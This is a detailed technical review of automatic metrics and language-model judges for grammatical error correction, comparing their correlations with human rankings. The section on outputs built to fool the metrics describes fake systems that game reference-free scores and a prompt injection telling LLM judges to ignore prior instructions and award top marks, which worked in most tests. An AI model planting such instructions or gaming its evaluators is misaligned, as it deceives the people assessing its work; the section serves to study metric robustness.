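In their Swedish study, Östling and colleagues cite much higher correlations for Czech, taken from *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (Náplava and colleagues, 2022). Three annotators rated about 15,500 different corrected sentences from 0 to 10, reading each in the context of its document. Pearson's *r* was 0.98 for M2 and ERRANT, 0.97 for GLEU, and 0.95 for I-measure, which scores how much an output improves on its source.

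The result is real, but the test was easy. It covered only five systems, most of them far apart in quality.

| System | M2 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical spellchecker | 45.1 | 7.63 |
| Neural, trained on artificial errors | 53.1 | 7.98 |
| Neural, also trained to translate | 67.4 | 8.35 |
| Neural, trained on an older corpus | 68.1 | 8.38 |
| Neural, trained on the new corpus | 73.0 | 8.74 |

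Almost any sensible metric would score a spellchecker below a neural system trained on thousands of annotated sentences. Only two of the systems were close, and Náplava and colleagues report that this pair made Spearman's ρ less stable. They measured correlations only at the system level, so their result doesn't show how often M2 gives the right correction of a sentence the higher score. They also left the human corrections out of the correlations, although the annotators rated them at 9.57, far above any system.

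Östling and colleagues offer a broader explanation for such high correlations. Developers have long built systems to score well on metrics such as GLEU and ERRANT, which reward cautious editing. These systems differ mainly in how many simple errors they find and fix, which the metrics measure well. A language model that rewrites sentences differs from them in more than the number of simple errors it fixes.

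The best β may also depend on how many errors the texts contain. For Czech, it was between 0.4 and 0.5 rather than 0.18. In the Czech corpus, 18.2% of the words and punctuation marks are wrong, compared with 8.2% in CoNLL-2014, and Náplava and colleagues suggest that recall deserves more weight when there are more errors to find.

### Adding the fluent corrections

SEEDA, the set of human judgements published in 2024, made it possible to repeat the test with neural systems. Kobayashi and colleagues first left out the uncorrected text, GPT-3.5 and the fluent human corrections, because these differed so much from the rest. That left 11 neural systems and the experts' minimal corrections. The table shows Pearson's *r* for these versions and for the 2014 systems.

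| Metric | Systems of 2014, whole sentences | SEEDA, whole sentences | SEEDA, edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| ERRANT | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| GLEU | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

M2 and ERRANT agree less well with the sentence judges on the newer systems, while GLEU agrees better. When Kobayashi and colleagues added GPT-3.5 and the fluent human corrections, most metrics' correlations with human judgments dropped sharply. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) also reports results with and without these two additions, as do several later studies.

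In September 2026, Ryu and colleagues published a new run of this test. When they added the two fluent versions, ERRANT's *r* fell from 0.39 to −0.58 with the edit-based judgements and from 0.24 to −0.66 with the sentence-based judgements.

A few versions of the text account for most of this change. The next table gives Spearman's ρ between the judges' edit-based ranks and ERRANT's ranks in the study by Ryu and colleagues. The second and third values match those in the study, and the other two can be calculated from the same ranks.

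| Versions included | ρ |
|---|---|
| 11 neural systems | 0.65 |
| and the minimal human corrections | 0.36 |
| and GPT-3.5 and the fluent human corrections | −0.13 |
| and the uncorrected text | 0.08 |

ERRANT's ranking of the 11 conventional systems agrees fairly well with the judges' ranking. Adding only the minimal human corrections nearly halves the correlation, because the judges rank them fifth of 14 and ERRANT ranks them thirteenth. Adding the uncorrected text makes the coefficient positive again, but only because ERRANT and the judges both rank it last. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore advise leaving it out.

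Pearson's *r* falls further than ρ because it takes the distances between scores into account. The judges scored the two fluent versions far above the other 12, so those two points largely determine the slope of the line. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, warn of the same weakness in machine translation, especially when a correlation is calculated from few scores.

Whether to leave out outliers depends on which systems are being compared. The 12-version figure is relevant for comparing conventional systems. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a language model is better than an older system needs the metric to handle the versions that the 12-version set omits.

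### Why published correlations differ

For the same 12 versions and the same edit-based judgements, Kobayashi and colleagues report an *r* of 0.70 for ERRANT, while Ryu and colleagues report 0.39. The difference is probably due to the references they used. SEEDA contains sources, outputs and judgements but no references, so each study has to choose its own, as Goto, Sakai and Watanabe point out in *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026).

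A third set of results supports this explanation. Goto and colleagues tested the metrics in their gec-metrics library using the two official CoNLL-2014 references, and Ryu and colleagues later used the same library. The table compares the two groups' values of *r* for the edit-based judgements. SOME is the reference-free metric that Yoshimura and colleagues built in 2020.

| Metric | Goto and colleagues, 12 versions | Goto and colleagues, 14 versions | Ryu and colleagues, 12 versions | Ryu and colleagues, 14 versions |
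|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.68 | −0.51 | 0.39 | −0.58 |
| GLEU | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| SOME | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

SOME has the same values in both studies, so the outputs and the human ranking must be the same. Only the metrics that use references differ. When the fluent versions are added, GLEU falls in one study and rises in the other. ERRANT's correlation turns negative in both, so that finding is more reliable than the exact size of the drop.

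Different implementations of the same metric can have just as large an effect. The developers of Scribendi, another reference-free metric, didn't release their program, so other researchers had to rebuild it. Goto and colleagues found three published values of its *r* with one of the 2015 rankings: 0.95, 0.89 and 0.30.

### How ties change the percentages

Ryu and colleagues also counted how often each metric matched the judges' preference between two systems, grouping the pairs by whether the systems rewrite sentences or correct them conventionally. These are the results for the edit-based judgements.

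| Systems compared | ERRANT | GLEU | SOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conventional systems | 53.8% | 51.6% | 55.6% |
| A rewriting and a conventional system | 39.8% | 52.7% | 67.1% |
| Two rewriting systems | 32.4% | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| All comparisons | 48.2% | 51.9% | 60.1% |

Some of the 67.6% of comparisons counted as misses for ERRANT are probably ties rather than cases where it scored the worse rewrite higher. If neither rewrite contains an edit from the references, both score zero. Suppose that ERRANT gives equal scores in 35 of 100 comparisons and scores the judges' favourite higher in 32 of the other 65. Its accuracy is then 32% if ties count as misses and 49% if they are left out.

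Ties declared by human judges also affect measured agreement. SEEDA's judges declared a tie in 27% of the edit-based comparisons. If a study counts those pairs as misses, a metric that never produces a tie can't score above 73% on these comparisons, and guessing would score about 36%.

The percentages in this table are lower than those in the same paper's main results, perhaps because the two treat ties differently. In the main results, ERRANT's accuracy on the 14 versions is 56.8% and SOME's is 75.8%. τ there is always twice the accuracy minus 1, which would be the case if Ryu and colleagues left ties out. SOME's accuracy drops to 60.1% in this table even though its scores rarely tie, which suggests that the table also counts human ties as misses, though it may instead use a different selection of pairs.

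Comparing metrics within a row of the table is safest, because they are all tested on the same pairs. ERRANT is less than two points behind SOME when both systems being compared are conventional, but 27 points behind when one of the systems rewrites.

Results in other papers also suggest ties. Kobayashi and colleagues report an accuracy of 57.3% and a τ of 0.31 for ERRANT on the edit-based judgements of the 12 versions. Without ties, that accuracy would give a τ of only 0.15. The two figures would be consistent if ERRANT gave equal scores in about an eighth of the comparisons, and these ties counted against accuracy but not against τ. Wu and colleagues report 47% and 0.13 for the sentence-based judgements with fluent corrections, which would imply ties in about a sixth of comparisons.

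Researchers in machine translation have tried to fix pairwise accuracy by giving credit for correctly predicted ties. They treat two metric scores as tied if the difference is small enough. Dilanni and Deutsch object that this measure still counts a tiny preference as much as a large one. They propose correlating the score differences between translations of the same source, so that large differences count for more.

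To compare the two measures, they scored a second and third round of human annotation as if each were a metric. These human judgements should agree with the first round better than any program does. For translations from English into German, the accuracy measure ranked the two rounds fifth and eighth among the metrics, while the new measure ranked them first and second. However, a single extreme score can distort the new measure more easily than the accuracy measure.

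### Judging edits with a metric for sentences

Metrics and judges disagree partly because ERRANT and M2 score edits, while the judges in the 2015 studies ranked whole sentences. An edit-based metric gives an uncorrected sentence the lowest possible score if the reference changes anything, but a judge may prefer that sentence to a version with new errors.

SEEDA contains both kinds of judgement for the same outputs, so Kobayashi and colleagues could measure the effect of this mismatch. The table shows Kendall's τ at the sentence level.

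| Metric | Judges ranked whole sentences | Judges marked edits |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| ERRANT | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| GLEU | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SOME | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have underestimated metrics based on edits. They recommend testing such metrics against human judgements of edits, and metrics that score whole sentences against human judgements of sentences. GLEU is an exception, because it scores whole sentences but agrees better with the judgements of edits.

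The edit-based judgements may also favour ERRANT because the human ranking made from them uses ERRANT's edits and F0.5. That could make the ranking and the metric agree more closely even where readers would prefer a different correction. The sentence-based judgements are probably the better test for a user who will read the corrected text.

### Systems that are nearly as good as each other

A metric can correlate highly with human judges over a wide range of systems and still fail to separate the best two. Kobayashi and colleagues sorted the 12 versions by human rank and calculated the correlation for four neighbours at a time. For most metrics, *r* alternated between positive and negative as they moved down the ranking. M2, ERRANT and GLEU often had no correlation or a negative one. The values were more stable with eight neighbours at a time.

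The ranks in the study by Ryu and colleagues show the same instability. ERRANT's ρ is −0.2 among the versions that judges ranked third to sixth by edits, and 0.8 among those ranked eleventh to fourteenth.

Kobayashi and colleagues take this as evidence that most metrics are not precise enough to compare strong systems. That is probably true, but the human ranking isn't precise enough either. In the edit-based ranking, the systems in eighth to eleventh place have almost the same score, and each could plausibly belong in any of the four places. A metric that orders them differently from the judges isn't necessarily wrong.

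Researchers often use metrics to compare systems of similar quality, because a new system usually improves only slightly on the previous best. Before relying on a metric to confirm such an improvement, they would need more human judgements of the two systems, and a correlation calculated over a dozen other systems can't replace those judgements.

### Ranking with metrics as people do

Human rankings and metric rankings also differ in how they combine results from many sentences. SEEDA's human ranking comes from applying TrueSkill to pairwise comparisons, whereas ERRANT pools its edit counts across sentences and other metrics average their sentence scores.

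In *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) removed this difference. For each sentence, they compared the metric's scores for every pair of systems and recorded which was higher. They then ran TrueSkill on these results, as if a judge had made the comparisons. The table shows how *r* changed for the edit-based judgements.

| Metric | 12 versions, usual method | 12 versions, TrueSkill | 14 versions, usual method | 14 versions, TrueSkill |
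|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.69 | 0.88 | −0.51 | −0.37 |
| GLEU | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| SOME | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

ERRANT gains the most, probably because comparisons, unlike pooling, give every sentence the same weight. Kobayashi and colleagues had already found that averaging ERRANT's F0.5 over sentences, without TrueSkill, raised its *r* from 0.70 to 0.86, so equal weighting may explain most of the gain.

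TrueSkill doesn't solve the problem of fluent corrections. When all 14 versions are included, ERRANT's correlation remains negative, because a fluent rewrite that matches few reference edits loses most of its comparisons however they are combined. GLEU gets slightly worse, which Goto and colleagues attribute to a remaining mismatch, since people don't judge a text by its short word sequences as GLEU does.

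Counting wins can also make a poor metric look worse, as the invented example shows. The metric's averages put systems A, B and C in the same order as the judges do, even though the metric usually prefers the wrong correction. But C wins four of its six comparisons, A wins three and B wins two, so a ranking by wins would put C first.

The change also affects earlier comparisons between metrics. Goto and colleagues note that *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* used TrueSkill for its language-model judges but averages or totals for the other metrics. Some of the language models' advantage could have come from this difference. When Goto and colleagues used TrueSkill for every metric, IMPARA, a much smaller reference-free model, had an *r* of 0.975 with the sentence-based human judgements of all 14 versions, compared with 0.952 for the best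 GPT-4 judge.

With this method, researchers need every competing system's outputs and can't simply copy scores from earlier papers. Adding a system can also change the others' scores. Researchers can't tell from the resulting rank whether a system makes too many bad edits or misses too many errors, so Goto and colleagues still recommend pooled precision and recall for that purpose.

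## Metrics beyond exact matching, and language models as judges

ERRANT's correlation with human judges turns negative when the systems' outputs include fluent rewrites, partly because ERRANT gives no credit for valid edits that are missing from the references. Some newer metrics still match edits against references, but less strictly. Others need no references and instead use a small model trained to rate outputs or a large language model as the judge.

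### Four kinds of edit

ERRANT counts a false positive if a system changes a phrase that the annotator left alone, or if both changed the phrase but worded it differently. *CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases. It aligns the source, the output and the references, cuts them all into the same number of chunks, and compares them chunk by chunk.

| Source | Reference | Output | Category |
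|---|---|---|---|
| the technologies | technologies | technologies | hit |
| for | to | in | wrong correction |
| were | have | were | under-correction |
| century | century | centuries | over-correction |

The program turns the number of edits in each category into four rates:

Hit = hits / (hits + wrong + missed)

Wrong = wrong / (hits + wrong + missed)

Under = missed / (hits + wrong + missed)

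Over = over-corrections / (hits + wrong + over-corrections)

All four are 1/3 here. The overall score for a test set is a weighted sum:

Score = 0.45 × Hit + 0.35 × (1 − Wrong) + 0.15 × (1 − Under) + 0.05 × (1 − Over)

The example scores 0.52. On the 2015 human rankings of the CoNLL-2014 systems, a version of CLEME2.0 that also weights edits by their effect on the sentence averaged an *r* of 0.79 across six sets of references, compared with 0.63 for ERRANT. Results on SEEDA conflict. With the two fluent versions included, Ryu and colleagues report an *r* of 0.63 for the edit-based judgements, while Zhan and colleagues report −0.59 for the half of SEEDA that comes from essays on social media. The two studies may have used different references or weights.

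The breakdown helps developers see whether a system changes too much or too little, but every category still depends on the references. Suppose a text has one error, and a system fixes it with valid wording that the reference lacks. CLEME2.0 counts the fix as a wrong correction, so the system scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. A system that leaves the error in place scores 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40, if making no edits counts as no over-correction. CLEME2.0 can therefore reward leaving text alone even more directly than F0.5 does.

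### How JELV judges edits that the references lack

JELV, which Zhan and colleagues published in November 2025, uses a trained classifier to decide whether each edit that isn't in the reference is valid. To isolate an edit, JELV builds two sentences that differ only in that edit and otherwise match the reference. For the learner's sentence about the actors, both versions would contain the corrected spelling "realistic", but one would end with the learner's "had a great performance" and the other with the system's "performed very well".

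Zhan and colleagues assembled 2,797 such pairs, about half of them valid. Three experts labelled the CoNLL-2014 pairs, using the neighbouring sentences as context, and discussed any they still disagreed on after two rounds. But 835 of the 1,459 valid pairs came from JFLEG's references, and nobody checked them. This is a weakness because Napoles and colleagues found that 23% of the JFLEG corrections they examined still sounded awkward.

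Three language models then judged the pairs. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a one-sentence explanation and a verdict, GPT-4o revised them, and Qwen-Max gave the final verdict. Agreement with the human labels rose from 84% after the first model to 90% after the second and 91% after the third. Running three large models on every edit is expensive, so Zhan and colleagues used them to label 12,416 more edits and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier is right 79% of the time. About 85% of the edits it accepts are valid, and its published scores imply that it recognises about 72% of all valid edits.

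JELV scores an output in five steps:

1. It compares the output with the reference. In the actors' sentence, the spelling correction is a true positive and "performed very well" is a false positive. JELV uses the chunks of an earlier version of CLEME2.0, so a different repair of the same phrase doesn't also count as a false negative. If all edits have equal weight, F0.5 is 0.56.
2. The classifier examines each false positive, and those it accepts become true positives. If it accepts the rewrite, F0.5 rises to 1.
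3. JELV divides the remaining false positives into changes to faulty text and changes to text that was already correct. It multiplies the number of changes to correct text by a factor α before calculating precision, so that needless changes can count for more or less than bad repairs.
4. The language model GPT-2 rates the fluency of the whole output. The rating is 1 / (1 + H), where H is the average negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-2 gives to each word. Predictable text has a low H and a high rating.
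5. The final score is (1 − γ) × F0.5 + γ × fluency, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 0.78 and H is 4, which gives a fluency rating of 0.20. The actors' sentence would then score 0.28 if the classifier rejected the rewrite and 0.38 if it accepted it. Lowering H to 3.5 would add less than 0.02 to the score. The classifier's decision can thus matter a lot even when fluency has most of the weight, because fluency ratings vary much less.

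Zhan and colleagues chose α and γ on half of SEEDA and tested them on the other half. On the social media essays, with the fluent versions included, JELV agreed with the edit-based judgements on 77% of pairs, compared with 69% for a large language model judge. Removing the classifier, the factor α or the fluency rating lowered agreement.

The results for whole systems are less convincing. When Zhan and colleagues tuned the weights for the highest *r* with the fluent versions included, the best γ was 1.00 on both halves of SEEDA, which reduces the formula to GPT-2's fluency rating. The reported *r* of 0.974 therefore does not depend on the references or the classifier, and a metric can rank SEEDA's systems almost as people do without using the source.

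Zhan and colleagues also used the classifier to filter extra training references written by language models. Retraining eight systems on the expanded data raised their M2 scores on CoNLL-2014 by 0.15 to 0.47 points and their JELV scores by 0.5 to 1.9 points. The larger JELV gain is partly circular, because JELV uses the same classifier that selected the new training data.

### Matching edits by their effect on the sentence

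In February 2026, Goto and colleagues introduced UOT-ERRANT, a metric that gives partial credit to an edit that resembles one in the reference. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. For each edit, it computes the embedding of the corrected sentence and of the same sentence without that edit. The difference between the two is the *edit vector*. Its length shows how much the edit changes the sentence, and its direction shows what kind of change it is.

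The program then compares the vectors by *optimal transport*, a method for moving material from one set of places to another with the least work. Each edit in the output is like a pile of earth and each edit in the reference like a hole, and the length of an edit's vector sets the size of its pile or hole. Moving earth between similar edits takes little work. The program may leave some earth behind and some holes unfilled, since a system can make needless edits or miss errors. The amount moved replaces the true positives, the earth left behind replaces the false positives, and the unfilled space replaces the false negatives. If the output's edits have a total size of 2.0, the reference's edits have a total size of 2.2, and the program moves 1.5, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.68 and F0.5 is 0.74.

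In an example from the paper, a learner wrote that a child "may suffer the pain in the entire life". The reference has "may suffer their entire life", and the system wrote "may suffer pain throughout their life". ERRANT counts none of the system's changes to this phrase as correct, but UOT-ERRANT pairs two of them with similar edits in the reference. When crowdworkers wrote fluent references and the fluent versions were included, UOT-ERRANT's ρ for the edit-based judgements was 0.85, higher than ERRANT's 0.51 but lower than GLEU's 0.92.

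UOT-ERRANT works badly on text with many punctuation errors. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, 32% of the systems' edits changed punctuation, compared with 6% in SEEDA, and UOT-ERRANT had the lowest *r* of the six reference-based metrics. A missing comma barely changes a sentence's embedding, so the metric gives the correction little weight. On average, a change to capitalization or spacing has about an eighth the weight of a spelling correction. The results also depend heavily on the model that supplies the embeddings. One replacement lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54, and another raised it to 0.96.

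A person still has to write a reference for every test sentence, with the right goal in mind. UOT-ERRANT can pair "throughout their life" with a similar edit in the reference, but if the annotator left a clause unchanged, it has nothing to pair with a fluent rewrite of that clause. JELV can credit such a rewrite, but only by using a definition of validity that people had to write and illustrate with labelled examples.

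### Scores without references

SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA need only the source and the output. Each combines a rating of the output's quality with a check that it doesn't differ too much from the source.

| Metric | Rating of the output | Check against the source |
|---|---|---|
| SOME | Two models trained on human ratings predict grammaticality and fluency | A third model predicts how well the meaning survives, with 2% of the weight |
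| Scribendi | 1 if GPT-2 finds the output more predictable than the source, 0 if nothing changed, −1 otherwise | The output scores −1 unless its text is more than 80% similar to the source |
| IMPARA | A model trained to tell better corrections from worse ones gives a score | The output scores 0 unless the two embeddings have a similarity above 0.9 |

SOME usually gives grammaticality a weight of 0.55, fluency 0.43 and meaning 0.02. (The 98% for fluency mentioned earlier comes from a different tuning.) IMPARA's developers trained it without human ratings, using corrected sentences with some of the edits removed. They estimated each edit's importance from how much it changed the sentence's embedding. Goto and colleagues suggest that IMPARA correlates better than SOME with human rankings because it learned to compare corrections, whereas SOME learned to rate each one separately.

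These metrics handle fluent rewrites much better than ERRANT does, since no reference limits the acceptable wording. But they are poor at detecting changes in meaning. Östling and colleagues cite a case in which SOME gave a very good score to "He He He He He" as a correction of "He is going school".

Scribendi has a different fault. In Labib and colleagues' results on the BEA-2019 development set, it ranks GPT-4o without fine-tuning first, at 0.684, ahead of every fine-tuned model and combination of systems, although that model's F0.5 is only 45.9. Labib and colleagues explain that Scribendi penalises extensive corrections, but this fits poorly with the result, because a prompted GPT-4o tends to change more than a fine-tuned one.

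A better explanation may be how Scribendi scores sentences that are already correct. It gives 0 points for leaving such a sentence alone, but 1 point for rewording it to be more predictable to GPT-2. Suppose that 40 of 100 sentences are already correct. A system that corrects only the other 60 can average at most 0.60, while a system that rewords all 100 can average 1. Scribendi thus rewards needless rewriting, as long as the new text stays similar enough to the old. GPT-4o may deserve its first place if the goal is fluent text, but its Scribendi score can't show that it kept the meaning.

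### Outputs built to fool the metrics

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, built fake correction systems to exploit these weaknesses. They ran the fake systems on the 4,384 sentences of the BEA-2019 development set and compared their scores with those of ten strong real systems. The table shows what each fake system returned for "You will be interesting in this job?" and its score on the whole set.

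| Metric attacked | Output | Score of the fake system | Best real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOME | The weather is mild. | 1.013 | 0.846 |
| Scribendi | What will be interesting in this job? | 4,179 | 2,200 |
| IMPARA | I hope it will be a suitable job for me. | 0.911 | 0.763 |

To exploit SOME, Goto and colleagues searched more than a million corrected sentences for the one with the best combined score for grammaticality and fluency. They found "The weather is mild." and returned it as the correction for every source sentence. Its meaning score for the question about the job was only 0.43, but SOME gives meaning a weight of 2%, so a perfect meaning score would have added just 0.01 to the total.

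The Scribendi attack replaces one word with another that makes the sentence more predictable. It earned a full point for about 95% of the sentences without trying to correct anything. For IMPARA, the program searched 3.6 million sentences for the 256 most similar to the source and returned whichever of those scored highest. The answer about a "suitable job" barely passed the similarity check, at 0.902, because both sentences are about a job.

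Language models acting as judges were vulnerable too. For every source sentence, the fake system returned an instruction to ignore the previous instructions and give this sentence the top score. Goto and colleagues tested this on three models, using one prompt that showed whole sentences and another that showed edits. The fake system came first in five of the six tests. In the sixth, where GPT-4o-mini judged edits, it ranked below some real systems.

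Most of the attacks fool only one kind of metric. For example, the sentence about the weather gets the lowest possible scores from Scribendi and IMPARA. Goto and colleagues therefore tried an *ensemble*, which ranks the systems by each metric and averages the ranks. No fake system then came first, and they conclude that the ensemble improves robustness, which it does, but not enough to make the ranking safe. In the ensemble of SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA, the system built to fool IMPARA still ranked above six of the ten real systems, because its outputs also scored very well on SOME.

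Averaging metrics also fails when most of them share a fault. In their work on gec-metrics, Goto and colleagues combined eight metrics, five of which use references. For the edit-based judgements of SEEDA's 12 versions, the ensemble's ρ was 0.98, the highest in that study. When they added the two fluent versions, the ensemble's *r* fell from 0.95 to 0.44, although SOME alone had an *r* of 0.94.

Few developers would submit "The weather is mild." as a correction, but some train their systems on a metric's scores, which could unintentionally teach a system to exploit the same weaknesses in the metric. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the highest-scoring outputs next to their sources, which are the only record of what the writer meant when the evaluation has no references.

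### Large language models as judges

A large language model can follow a written description of what makes a good correction. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) tested this on SEEDA. The models were given a source with up to five corrections and scored each correction from 1 to 5. For prompts that asked about whole sentences, the table shows the sentence-level agreement between the models' scores and the edit-based judgements of the 12 versions.

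| Judge | Criterion stressed in the prompt | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | none | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | none | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | grammaticality | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | meaning | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | fluency | 0.66 |

GPT-4's best result was well above SOME's 0.51 in the same study. The smaller models did much worse, partly because they tended to give several corrections the same score. Replacing "grammaticality" with "fluency" in the prompt raised GPT-4's τ from 0.615 to 0.662, which again suggests that SEEDA's judges cared about fluency.

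Later studies got less consistent results. In their work on gec-metrics, Goto and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4. When it judged edits, its *r* was 0.31 on the 12 versions and −0.76 on all 14, while the 2024 study had reported 0.91 and 0.85 for GPT-4. On the systems of 2014, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 all had slightly negative correlations with the human ranking, between −0.07 and −0.25, while SOME reached 0.96. Those systems made few changes to the text, so the language models may have had trouble telling their outputs apart.

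Ryu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with GPT-4.1-mini. When they asked it to rank whole sentences, it agreed with the edit-based judgements on 74% of pairs, but its *r* for the 12 versions was only 0.20. The 2024 study had reported 0.96 for GPT-4 with its basic prompt. Besides using a different model, Ryu and colleagues asked for a ranking instead of scores from 1 to 5.

The change from scores to ranks could explain how a judge can be right about most pairs and still rank the systems badly. A rank only compares a system with the others in its group, so a system that comes second among weak systems looks better than one that comes third among strong ones. If the program averages ranks over many groups, a system's result depends partly on which systems it was compared with. TrueSkill, which the 2024 study used, accounts for the strength of the other systems.

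GPT-4.1-mini's *r* rose from 0.20 to 0.77 when the two fluent versions were included. The model evidently rated those two far above the rest, as people did, and they dominate the coefficient. A high *r* on all 14 versions is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose between two ordinary systems.

The prompt also sets the goal of the correction. Ryu and colleagues tell the model to penalise unnecessary changes when it judges edits, but ask for natural and clear text when it judges sentences. Someone has to decide which of these the user wants, then check against a sample of human judgements that the model applies the instruction as intended.

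### Training a small judge on preferences

A *reward model* is a model that learns to give higher scores to the outputs that judges prefer. Its training data consist of pairs of corrections, each with a label for the preferred one. If R(A) and R(B) are the model's scores for two corrections of the same source, the usual method treats the chance that a judge prefers A as:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(R(A) − R(B))</sup>)

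Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

Ryu and colleagues built a reward model called SURE, which they published in September 2026. They produced its training data in four steps:

1. They took source sentences from BEA-2019 and JFLEG that had at least ten words and at least two errors. They left out CoNLL-2014 because SEEDA uses the same essays.
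2. For each source, they gathered human corrections and systems' outputs, and had GPT-4o write one minimal correction and one fluent rewrite.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compared pairs of these corrections. Each model chose the better one overall and the better one for grammaticality, faithfulness to the source's meaning, and fluency. It also recorded which of the source's errors each correction had fixed. The prompt said that the amount of editing should not matter.
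4. They kept only pairs on which all three models agreed about the overall choice, which was 60% of the 8,093 pairs. From these they drew 2,400 for training.

SURE learns to predict the overall choice, the choice for each criterion, and whether each error in the source was fixed. It scores new corrections using only the source and the output. The table compares it with other metrics on the edit-based judgements. The figures come from Ryu and colleagues, who copied the GPT-4 figures from the 2024 study.

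| Metric | *r*, 12 versions | *r*, 14 versions | Pairwise accuracy, 14 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.39 | −0.58 | 56.8% |
| CLEME2.0 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 67.0% |
| JELV | 0.97 | 0.95 | 75.7% |
| Scribendi | 0.83 | 0.72 | 74.2% |
| IMPARA | 0.90 | 0.90 | 74.7% |
| SOME | 0.90 | 0.94 | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging edits | 0.58 | 0.89 | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging sentences | 0.20 | 0.77 | 74.1% |
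| GPT-4, with stress on fluency | 0.97 | 0.98 | 81.2% |
| SURE | 0.93 | 0.98 | 79.6% |

By the stricter count, which groups pairs by style of correction, SURE's accuracy is 65.4%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-4.1-mini judging edits and 60.1% for SOME. SURE is most accurate when comparing a rewriting system with a conventional one, at 73.3%. Its accuracy is 60.4% on pairs of conventional systems and 58.1% on pairs of rewriting systems.

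Ryu and colleagues trained SURE with and without fluent rewrites in the training data. Including them raised accuracy by 2.1 points when comparing a rewriting system with a conventional one, but lowered it by 2.3 points when comparing two conventional systems. On the sentence-based judgements, the drop was 3.7 points. Training a judge to value rewriting may therefore make it worse at comparing small corrections.

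SURE is weakest at judging faithfulness. In its training data, the correction that won overall also won on grammaticality in 2,367 of the 2,400 pairs and on fluency in 2,179, but on faithfulness in only 1,264, or 53%. The overall label therefore gives the model almost no signal to prefer the more faithful correction. Ryu and colleagues also tested SURE on a separate set of human ratings of meaning. It identified the more faithful correction in 54% of pairs, and in 73% of those where the ratings differed by at least one point. SOME scored 84% and 99%, but it had been trained on that dataset. SOME's model of meaning may therefore be quite good, but the metric gives it hardly any weight.

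Wu and colleagues trained their reward model, RM-EVAL, on SEEDA's human judgements. It has only 1.5 billion parameters, but with fluent corrections included, it agreed with the sentence-based judgements on 84% of pairs, with a τ of 0.62. GPT-5, acting as a judge without such training, reached 83% and 0.63. The test pairs weren't in RM-EVAL's training data, but they came from the same 15 versions of the text as the training pairs. RM-EVAL may have partly learned to recognise the systems that SEEDA's judges liked, so its accuracy on new systems could be lower.

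### Whether judges favour text like their own

A language model may give higher scores to wording that it would have generated itself. Östling and colleagues found a possible case when they scored Swedish corrections with a version of Scribendi based on GPT-SW3, a Swedish language model. GPT-3's corrections scored 0.69 and the human references 0.68, although human raters had found many errors in GPT-3's output. Östling and colleagues consider this unsurprising because GPT-3 and GPT-SW3 belong to the same family.

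However, the difference is tiny, and the references were minimal corrections. Scribendi would probably score a more fluent text higher whoever wrote it, so this result doesn't show whether the higher score comes from the models being related or from the text being more fluent.

The same question applies to SURE's training data. GPT-4o wrote 62.5% of the preferred corrections and 40.4% of the rejected ones, and one of the three judges was GPT-4.1-mini, from the same developer. The other two judges, Claude and Grok, also had to agree, which limits the influence of any one model's preferences but doesn't remove preferences that all three share. Hossain and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes.

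Ryu and colleagues looked for such a shared preference in the 12 pairs where their annotators agreed on whether a rewrite or another correction was better. The annotators chose the rewrite in ten pairs, and the language models chose it in eight. This gives no sign that the models favour rewrites too much, but 12 pairs are too few to rule it out. People reached a consensus on 31 pairs of the kind used for training, and the models' overall choice matched it in 24 of them.

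A more direct test would use corrections by several language models that people had rated as equally good. If each model, acting as judge, chose its own corrections more often than the other judges chose them, that would clearly show a preference for its own work. None of these studies ran such a test, so it is safer not to use a model as a judge when its own corrections, or those of a closely related model, are being compared.

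A metric can also inherit a bias from the systems whose outputs it learned from. SOME learned from the outputs of cautious systems. Ryu and colleagues found that, across SEEDA's systems, SOME's meaning score falls as its fluency score rises. This could be because rewriting loses some of the meaning, or because SOME's model wrongly scores new wording as a change in meaning. Only people who read the rewrites and know what the writer intended can tell which explanation is right.

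## How to combine automatic scores with human judgement

People can't read every output of every version of a system, and a metric may not penalize a fluent correction that changes the writer's meaning. An evaluator therefore needs both metrics and human judges, but to answer different questions. The evaluator must first decide whether the system should make minimal corrections or rewrite for fluency, and state this in the system's prompt, the judges' instructions and the prompt of any language model used as a judge. Otherwise the judges may reward a different kind of correction from the one the system makes.

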